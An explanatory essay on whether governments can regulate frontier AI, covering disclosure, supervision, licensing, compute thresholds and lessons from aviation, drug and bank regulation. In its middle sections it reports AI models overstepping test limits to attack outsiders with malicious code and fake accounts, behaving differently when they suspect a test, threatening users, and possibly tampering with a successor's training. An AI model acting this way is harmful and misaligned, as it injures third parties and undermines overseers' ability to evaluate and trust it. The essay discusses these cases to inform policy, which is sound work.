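# Can Governments Effectively Regulate Frontier AI?

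## What would it mean to regulate frontier AI effectively, and why do some doubt it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems companies build on them. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions, draft a contract or operate a computer. Governments have begun to write rules for these models. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and laws on frontier developers in California and New York took effect in 2026. *Regulating AI Development*, by the physicist Steven Koonin (2026), counts some 370 measures on AI that US state legislators introduced in 2026.

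Many people doubt that such rules can work. They argue that the technology is too new and changes too fast, that its developers are hard to find and track, and that malicious people will get it whatever the law says. The strength of these doubts depends on what a government would regulate and what would count as success.

### From chips to release

A developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model, buys or rents tens or hundreds of thousands of chips designed to do many simple calculations at once, and runs them together in large data centres. The first stage of training takes weeks or months. The model processes an enormous body of text, images and other data, predicting missing or upcoming pieces, and after each error the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights. Once training ends, the weights are for practical purposes the model itself, stored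 as files that anyone who has them can copy, run and alter. In a second stage, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, then adds software around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers use it to decide which models a law covers. Legal duties begin above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California.

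Most leading developers sell access to their models but keep the weights private. Customers send requests and receive only the answers, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them unobserved and remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall them. Some companies do both. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and sold subscriptions to it until demand exceeded its computing capacity three days later. It planned to publish the full weights by July 27 so that other organisations could host and modify the model themselves, Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

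Few organisations work at the frontier. *The State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), describes a race between three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, two models lead the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on a different test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Open-weight models follow some months later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days they took to match earlier frontier scores, and on December 3 put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

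The leading group is so small because developing frontier AI costs so much. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The hardware is also concentrated in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

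### What a government can do

Governments have six main tools for influencing frontier AI companies. Several appear in bills now before the US Congress, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

- Disclosure duties oblige a developer to publish, or report to officials, facts about its models, tests and safety practices. The California and New York laws contain duties of this kind.
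- Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information from a firm and have discretion in how they respond, as bank examiners do. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
- Pre-release review is government testing of a model before it reaches the public. It can be voluntary, as under a US executive order of June 2026, or a legal requirement.
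- Licensing forbids an activity without permission. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm after the event, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- Export controls require permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Advanced chips are the obvious case.

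In practice, governments combine these approaches and also rely on private parties. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A know-your-customer rule would make companies that rent out computing power verify who their largest customers are and report suspicious ones.

### Three standards of effectiveness

"Effective" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about AI regulation often have different ones in mind.

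The most demanding standard is prevention, which a rule meets if nobody builds or releases the kind of model it forbids. One determined developer in one country is enough to make the rule fail.

A rule meets the standard of reducing risk if the expected harm (each possible harm weighted by its probability) is lower with the rule than without it. Delay counts in the rule's favour, because defenders can use the time. Side effects also count, so a rule that drove careful developers out of business and left careless ones alone could stop some dangerous releases and still raise the total risk.

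The third standard is whether officials know who is developing frontier models, what those models can do and what precautions the developers take. A government can meet this standard without having the power to stop a release, but it will struggle to use that power well if it lacks this information.

Controls on nuclear weapons show how a rule can fail the first standard, prevention, and still meet the second, reducing risk. Non-proliferation succeeded in "slowing but not preventing" their spread, in Koonin's words, and only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. If fewer states have nuclear weapons than would otherwise have had them, or some got them later, the controls reduced the risk.

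Giving governments more information about frontier models has often looked like the easiest place to begin. The policy researchers Toner and Fist came to that view after an early series of workshops on frontier regulation, to which Microsoft and OpenAI lent staff as technical contributors. They favoured a registry in which developers would report each model's training compute, test results, and risk management and security practices. Nobody could legally use, buy or sell an unregistered model, which would give legitimate developers a reason to register. Toner and Fist thought licences and compulsory safety tests were premature because agencies lacked expertise, nobody had agreed which tests to run, and heavy requirements might push developers to design around the rules. The bills of December 2026 go much further than a registry, but the same obstacles affect whether these stronger tools would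 reduce risk or only appear to.

### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin, a former US Under Secretary for Science now at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, argues that the phrase "regulate AI" conflates two different projects. The first is governing how people use AI within a country, in areas such as hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing or driving. He thinks this is feasible and points out that governments already do it. The second is governing the research and large-scale training that produce ever more capable models. He thinks traditional approaches largely fail here, and he accuses advocates of using the evident feasibility of the first project to make the second seem credible.

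He gives three reasons: outsiders cannot easily detect AI development, states break agreements that reduce their power, and the benefits of AI are too broad for restraint to last. On the last point, he again compares AI with nuclear weapons. A state that held back AI would be giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, rather than a means of mass destruction. He argues that oncologists and farmers would therefore join the opposition, and that no administration could resist them indefinitely.

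Koonin's scepticism is narrower than it first sounds when measured against the three standards. He rejects prevention outright. But he would regulate frontier developers in the United States to give government sight of their work, requiring them to document their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents and to open those records to a government body. On risk reduction, he thinks governance can shape outcomes "at the margin", but also that a rule which slowed Western developers without equally slowing others would make matters worse.

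The slogan that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself predates Koonin's paper, and it has a standard reply. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, accepts that rules at the point of use are useful but argues that they are not enough on their own. The developer of a general-purpose model can assess its capabilities better than the many businesses downstream, which may lack both the expertise and the access. Dangerous capabilities will also often appear first in frontier models. This reply is persuasive about who holds the relevant knowledge, but it does not show that a government can reach every developer, which Koonin denies.

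Part of that dispute is about whom to count. Koonin describes frontier development as the work of hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries, while Benaich counts three companies. Both descriptions can be fair, since many organisations train capable models but very few train the most capable ones. A rule covering everything that was at the frontier a year ago would therefore apply to many more organisations than a rule aimed at the newest capabilities.

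### Where the sceptical case came from

The attorney Matthew Scherer made much of the current argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), a law review article written before large language models existed. He asked why AI might be harder to regulate than the industrial hazards of the twentieth century. Nuclear plants and chemical works were expensive and easy to see, and their staff had to work on site, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was creating a danger and where. Scherer argued that AI research differs in four ways.

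AI research is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure and anyone with a computer and an internet connection can contribute. It is diffuse, because the contributors may live far apart and belong to no common organisation. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code to which users had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On a single day that month nine people made nineteen changes, and the profiles that gave a location listed four countries. AI research is also discrete, because a builder can assemble a system from separate components that strangers designed years earlier for other purposes. And it is opaque, because the workings of an AI system may be secret and resist reverse engineering, whereas makers and mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts interact. A country that regulated its own citizens' share of a project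 like scikit-learn might barely affect the project, and a firm that found the rules intrusive could move the work abroad.

Scherer did not conclude that regulation was hopeless. Courts had long apportioned blame among the makers of a car's components, and could do the same for software. Legislators could reduce opacity by requiring firms to publish code, or by limiting the liability of those that disclosed more. Development could be discreet and diffuse, since people can build AI in a garage, but the important AI would probably come from large firms, which regulators can find. Scherer noted that Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in 2014 and that every other large technology company had its own AI projects. Their size would matter even more, Scherer added, if computing power turned out to be crucial.

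It did turn out to be crucial, and the prediction has held up well at the frontier, because no one can spend $10 billion a quarter unnoticed. It holds less well for models a few months behind the frontier, where people in many places can download and modify open-weight models, much as they once modified scikit-learn.

The philosopher John Danaher, in a post for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of emerging technology, sorted Scherer's case into three arguments. One, the definitional argument, holds that AI will be difficult to regulate effectively because nobody can adequately define "artificial intelligence". Scherer had shown that the leading textbook alone offered eight definitions. Danaher thought the argument depended on what counts as "adequate". Legislators regulate energy, medicine and transport without precise definitions, and could write a broad definition for AI and let the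 regulator decide what deserves scrutiny.

The term "frontier AI" raises a smaller version of the same difficulty. Toner and Fist distinguished models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes every few months, from all models above some fixed level of danger, a group that only grows. They thought the first definition more workable. A compute threshold helps make it more precise, but gives developers a reason to count their compute in ways that keep them below it, just as people split bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report them.

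Danaher's other two headings concern timing. After-the-fact arguments apply once a system is in use. If it behaves in ways its makers could not reasonably foresee, a court may find nobody liable, and if people lose control of it, a remedy may come too late. Danaher considered the liability gap manageable because the law already has strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. He took loss of control more seriously. Before-the-fact arguments, which include those based on Scherer's four features, apply during research and development. Danaher judged diffuseness and opacity the hardest of the four, diffuseness because it calls for global coordination, which has a poor record.

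People wary of regulation are no longer the only doubters. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some in the AI safety community gave up hope of a policy solution in late 2026, as evidence grew that AI was speeding up AI companies' own work. The three journalists call that premature, but they concede that most measures in the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider a very long wait.

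### The three arguments as premises

The doubts that recur from Scherer to the present come down to three arguments. In the strong form given here, each is meant to show that regulation would not even reduce the risk, let alone prevent harm.

The argument from novelty concerns the people who write the rules:

1. A rule works only if its authors understand what they are regulating, and only if it still fits the technology by the time officials enforce it.
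2. Frontier AI is so new that officials, and to a large extent developers, do not understand what a model can do or why it does it.
3. Frontier AI changes faster than governments can write and revise rules. Scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem.
4. Therefore rules for frontier AI will not work.

The argument from tracking concerns enforcement:

1. A government can enforce a rule only on developers whom it can find and whose conduct it can check.
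2. Developers can train capable models with published methods and commercially available chips, in places that look like any other data centre, and can copy the weights across borders in moments.
3. Therefore a government cannot reliably find developers or check what they do.
4. Therefore it cannot enforce rules on frontier AI.

The argument from malicious actors grants that governments can find and control the law-abiding developers, and holds that this would not help:

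1. The gravest danger from frontier AI is misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause harm.
2. People who intend serious harm do not obey rules about AI.
3. They can get a capable model whatever the law says, by downloading one, stealing one, using one from a country with laxer rules or training their own.
4. Therefore regulation burdens law-abiding people and leaves the gravest danger as it was.

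## Is frontier AI too new and too fast-changing for rules to work?

Sceptics who say frontier AI is too new to regulate make several separate claims: lawmakers cannot define it, nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, the tests for dangerous abilities are immature, and any law will be out of date when it takes effect. Each claim is partly true, but they count against different kinds of rule. Immature tests, for example, are a serious problem for a licensing scheme but matter little for a duty to report accidents.

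### An old dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say how. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

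Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse once they discovered a mistake. He did not treat the dilemma as a reason to give up on early regulation, though people often cite it as one.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant is closely associated with the pacing problem, the law's lag behind technology. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, Marchant gave two causes. Legislators write rules as though a technology will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. The pacing problem differs from Collingridge's dilemma because it does not depend on ignorance, since a legislature that understood a technology perfectly could still take four years to pass a law about it.

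Frontier AI combines the two difficulties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the result an evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so quickly, governments that act early may lock in policies that do not work, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, and the report adds that a bad law can become entrenched too.

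### Defining what the law covers

Legislators regulate energy and transport without exact definitions, as Danaher pointed out, so the vagueness of "artificial intelligence" is no great obstacle. The word "model" is harder to define. Developers may retrain an existing model, combine several, or attach new software instead of building one from scratch, and a law that imposes duties on each "new model" has to specify which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a strict definition would require major disclosures after every minor adjustment, while a looser one could easily miss the changes that matter.

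Training compute raises similar questions. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved point, do the repeated operations count twice? Do the operations that produced artificial training data count at all? Each question has several possible answers, and two American states might choose different ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have obstructed legislation before.

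A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this creates a perverse incentive, because a developer that comes under the law only when it discovers a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one.

The definitional objection therefore applies most strongly to rules that approve products one at a time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and an official may then veto the release. Approval regulation works for medicines partly because the regulator can identify what it is approving, a particular molecule. A frontier model that its developer alters every few weeks is not as stable. Rules that do not depend on where one model ends and the next begins mostly avoid this problem.

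### Abilities that nobody predicted

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued early on that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, because developers train a model on a simple task such as predicting text and discover afterwards what else it has learned. Safeguards are unreliable, so developers cannot be sure of preventing harm once many people use a model. Dangerous abilities can also spread quickly to people who evade the safeguards altogether. The paper's 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, still saw a role for regulation. Since nobody could say in advance which model would be dangerous, they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might be.

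In 2023, researchers could write that no released model appeared to have the severe abilities they feared. Three years later, Ziosi and colleagues describe once-hypothetical risks as serious, documented concerns. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Developers have also learned to raise a model's performance after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it had more time to work through a question. An official who tested such a model with little computing power could underestimate what it would do for a customer who used much more.

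Frontier models can surprise specialist testers too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. In nine of 43 runs it took actions that affected real people and organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found out when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

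The claim that nobody can predict a model's abilities is therefore largely right, and a rule that tries to list every dangerous ability in advance would not work. Governments could instead require developers to search for dangerous abilities before and after release, which does not need the same foresight. Anderljung and colleagues proposed such a rule, under which a developer would repeat its risk assessment and update its safeguards whenever significant new information came to light.

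### What a test can establish

How much such a search achieves depends on how good the tests are. Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials produce enough cases for ordinary statistics. AI testers often have neither advantage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, said that the field still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation.

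A further problem has grown since then, as models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. After the July incident, AISI researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often various models would attack an outsider unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and its Opus 5.5 never did.

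The researchers could not tell whether this apparently rapid progress meant that the newer Anthropic models were better behaved or only better at spotting a test. Mythos 5 had raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

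Questioning a model does not settle the matter either. In a related experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. The more evidence it had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it kept attacking in every run.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out what this does to safety claims. They take the rate of some behaviour in tests, P_T, and the rate in ordinary use, P_D, and call the gap between them the evaluation differential:

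ED = P_T − P_D

Suppose a rule allows a model to deceive people in at most 10% of cases, and the model passes because it does so in 5% of tests. If other evidence suggests that it deceives people about 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use than in tests (an ED of −20), its rate in ordinary use is about 25%, far over the limit. Averaging more results does not reveal this difference if the average mixes the two settings, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

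Nobody has a good general estimate of the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they prompted it to think it was being tested. The evidence from robotics is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. Overall, however, suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model received an unsafe request to pour a liquid and suspected a test. It reasoned that refusing might be correct but that the test probably called for pouring, and it poured the liquid.

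A failed safety test is more informative than a passed one. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test, but a model that behaves well may behave differently in ordinary use. Officials can therefore justify a restriction after a failed test more easily than they can certify safety after a pass. This is a problem for pre-release review and licensing, since both end in permission. Officials also need access to the model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never bypassed before.

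### Which parts of a law go out of date

Technical details in AI rules can quickly become outdated. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI announced o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at writing code. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

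The bill also contained a duty to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. That duty would have made as much sense for o1-mini as for any earlier model, but the bill's threshold excluded o1-mini. The pacing problem is most severe for numbers, lists and test procedures, and much milder for general obligations. Legislators can respond by minimizing the detail in the law itself that is likely to become outdated.

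### Broad duties and changeable standards

One design does this by having the legislature enact a general duty, such as reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and a body with technical staff write standards for what that duty currently requires. The standards cover which tests a developer must run, how it must protect its weights, and when it must call in outside experts. The body revises them as the technology changes, without any change to the law. Carpenter and Ezell note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its European counterparts are already developing AI standards, which later laws could require firms to follow. The California report would go further and let officials adjust the threshold for a measure such as training compute or replace the measure altogether.

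Critics object that a broad duty is too vague for developers to know beforehand what a court or an agency will consider reasonable, so they may spend too much or too little on caution. But developers already face this uncertainty under ordinary negligence law, which lets American courts hold a company liable for carelessness. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047's duty as partly a more specific version of that obligation. Written standards would reduce the vagueness.

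Those standards let an agency update a test, but the same discretion lets it favour one company or demand tests that achieve nothing. Governments also have few people with the technical knowledge to use that discretion well. Legislators can limit the damage by making the agency publish its reasons and letting courts review them. They cannot remove discretion altogether without writing the details into the law, where they would go out of date.

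Capture is the hardest of these objections to answer. An agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the risk is high where a handful of companies employ most of the experts. People also move between the two sides. Two contributors to Carnegie's 2026 report have since joined AI companies, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. Such moves show how small the pool of expertise is, though they prove nothing about anyone's motives. The usual reply, also given in the California report, is to draw on the industry's knowledge while having independent people verify its claims. That works only if the verifiers have enough access and money to disagree with the companies.

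### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on large developers. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and on how it had tested for them. It would also disclose any decision likely to produce a large jump in ability or a serious risk, whether or not that decision created a "new model".

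The approach is attractive for a government short of expertise because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and a generalist can read a company's accounts more easily than its training records. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent almost ten times the proposed annual threshold on computing in one quarter of 2026. Duties on the developer also cover dangers that no model test would reveal, such as a stolen training method, a saboteur on the staff, or a powerful model that the company uses internally and never releases. American law already regulates many financial firms partly by their size, because their products change quickly and one weak process can endanger the rest.

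Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could not easily escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, they say, and evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that the rule covers too few developers. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, the largest companies will no longer be the only ones that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but argue that the most advanced developers would still need special oversight and that governments should make critical infrastructure more resistant to attack. Their argument justifies regulating the leaders, but their proposals would do little to protect against an ability that appears in an open-weight model some months later. A spending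 threshold could also become a poor guide to which developers matter if automated research made frontier training much cheaper.

### How much evidence should come first?

Both designs leave open how strict the duties should be, and researchers disagree about how much proof of danger a government needs before imposing strict ones. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Stanford's Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom had given a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence.

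*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that such a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. An unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

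They added that industries have used calls for more evidence as a delaying tactic, and quoted a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also pointed out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the ties do not make its argument wrong.

The two camps have since moved closer. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to gather more evidence. Casper and colleagues say regulation should first aim to identify and study risks. They favour starting with process rules, which require developers to investigate and document, over rules that dictate what developers may build.

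Stronger measures, such as bans and licences, remain disputed. Casper and colleagues show convincingly that missing evidence is not a sign of safety, but since it doesn't prove danger either, their argument supports compulsory disclosure much better than it supports a ban or a licence. To justify either of those, a government would need evidence of a particular danger, or a reason to think that waiting for it would cause unacceptable harm.

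### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Disclosure rules are meant to escape the evidence dilemma by starting with obligations that are easy to reverse, much as Collingridge advised. Officials compare developers' accounts of their precautions with one another and with the serious incidents developers report, and legislators use the results to write stricter or looser rules. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called California's SB 53 a blueprint for this kind of "evidence-generating" transparency. The law lets developers design their own precautions and gives government bodies a way to check developers' claims.

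The obvious danger is that a company produces the documents and changes nothing. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law does not require a developer that identifies a catastrophic risk to mitigate it. If the law is judged by whether it reduces risk, this is a serious gap.

Supporters can reply that publication still tells officials what developers are doing, which meets the least demanding of the three standards of effectiveness, and gives employees, journalists and courts a written promise to hold a company to. But a company can write its promises so loosely that it can hardly break them. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in these documents as one of the choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. They also say that the state needs more capacity to evaluate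 models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Without both, legislators would have to rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions of their precautions.

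## How did regulators cope with earlier industries they did not understand?

Officials knew little about aircraft, medicines or banks when they began to regulate them, and learned as they went. Supporters of AI regulation often cite this history to answer objections based on AI's novelty. But the learning took decades, much of it followed disasters, and officials had to learn in a different way for each industry.

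### Aircraft

The US Congress made the Commerce Department responsible for air safety in 1926, before anyone had flown a jet or carried passengers in a pressurised cabin. Officials could license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. When a crash revealed a danger nobody had foreseen, they could require manufacturers to test for it.

The British inquiry into the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good example. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people. Government engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split because the repeated strain had cracked the metal. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, but on a cabin section it had already subjected to unusually high pressure, which had unintentionally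 made the metal more resistant to fatigue. Aviation authorities later tightened the fatigue rules.

Flying has since become much safer. According to *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024), the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a roughly 39-fold drop. Regulation was only part of the reason, since better engines, navigation and training also contributed.

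Certification failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing gave this software about four times as much control over the tail as first planned, and key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

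### Medicines

The first American drug law, passed in 1906, required honest labels but no testing. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without checking that it was safe, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time, the drug could go on sale.

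Congress strengthened drug law in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better data. The new law required manufacturers to show in controlled trials that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. When the agency applied this standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Congress had taken 56 years to go from requiring honest labels to requiring proof that drugs worked, and the FDA still hadn't finished reviewing the older drugs in 1984.

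Trials also miss safety problems. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Vioxx was an extreme case, but safety problems often emerge after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. Manufacturers withdrew only three over safety, but about a third of the products were withdrawn or received a new serious warning or a safety alert, typically about four years after approval.

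### Banks

Officials could not tell from the outside whether a bank's loans were good. A law of 1864 let federal examiners inspect the books of nationally chartered banks and question their officers under oath. A bank changes every day as it lends and invests, so examiners had to keep coming back. Some eventually stayed permanently at the largest banks.

Examination alone did not keep banks safe. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. After the federal government began insuring deposits in 1934, failures became rare, with fewer than ten in most years from the mid-1940s to the early 1970s. Much of this decline was due to insurance, which gave depositors less reason to rush to withdraw their money. But another 465 banks failed between 2008 and 2012.

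Before the 2008 crisis, examiners working inside the largest banks studied each bank closely but paid too little attention to how losses at one would spread to others. Supervisors responded with stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock, and with reviews that examine the same issue at several banks at once.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 for a different reason. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, supervisors had 31 open warnings at the bank, about three times the average for its peers. They had identified many of its weaknesses but did not make it fix them quickly enough. Depositors then withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

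### What carries over to AI

Accident investigation is the easiest of these methods to apply to AI, because investigators need neither a definition of a "model" nor a complete list of dangers. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar to the Comet inquiry when it recreated its July 2026 hacking incident in simulation. But aviation regulators could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and the same design stayed in service for decades. Frontier developers replace their models within months. If an AI accident could kill a large part of the population, a government would have to act before one happened.

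The great strength of approval before sale is that a company must produce evidence before it can earn anything, but this approach is harder to transfer to AI. Carpenter and Ezell's 2024 analysis of an "FDA for AI" found two problems besides the changing models and unknown harms that already make testing difficult. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas a model can also harm people who never used it. One company usually answers for a drug, but several may train, modify and deploy an AI system, so it is less clear who should apply for approval.

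Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of requiring approval later. They thought governments could first learn from less demanding rules while researchers improved the tests. The history of the FDA suggests much the same, since Congress required safety data 24 years before it required proof that a drug worked. Koonin is more doubtful. He thinks requiring models to pass formal safety tests before release is unlikely to work for AI, because the risks are too broad, the models have too many uses, and the technology changes too fast.

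Bank supervision fits frontier AI best. Supervisors can keep up with a company that is constantly changing and ask for information that no standard form covers, which makes it harder for the company to satisfy the rules on paper while ignoring their purpose. They mostly check how well a company manages its own risks, and look at the underlying data when something seems wrong. Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) for supervising AI companies this way, with powers to delay, change or reverse a model's release.

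A supervisor would also see risks that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a new model internally, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

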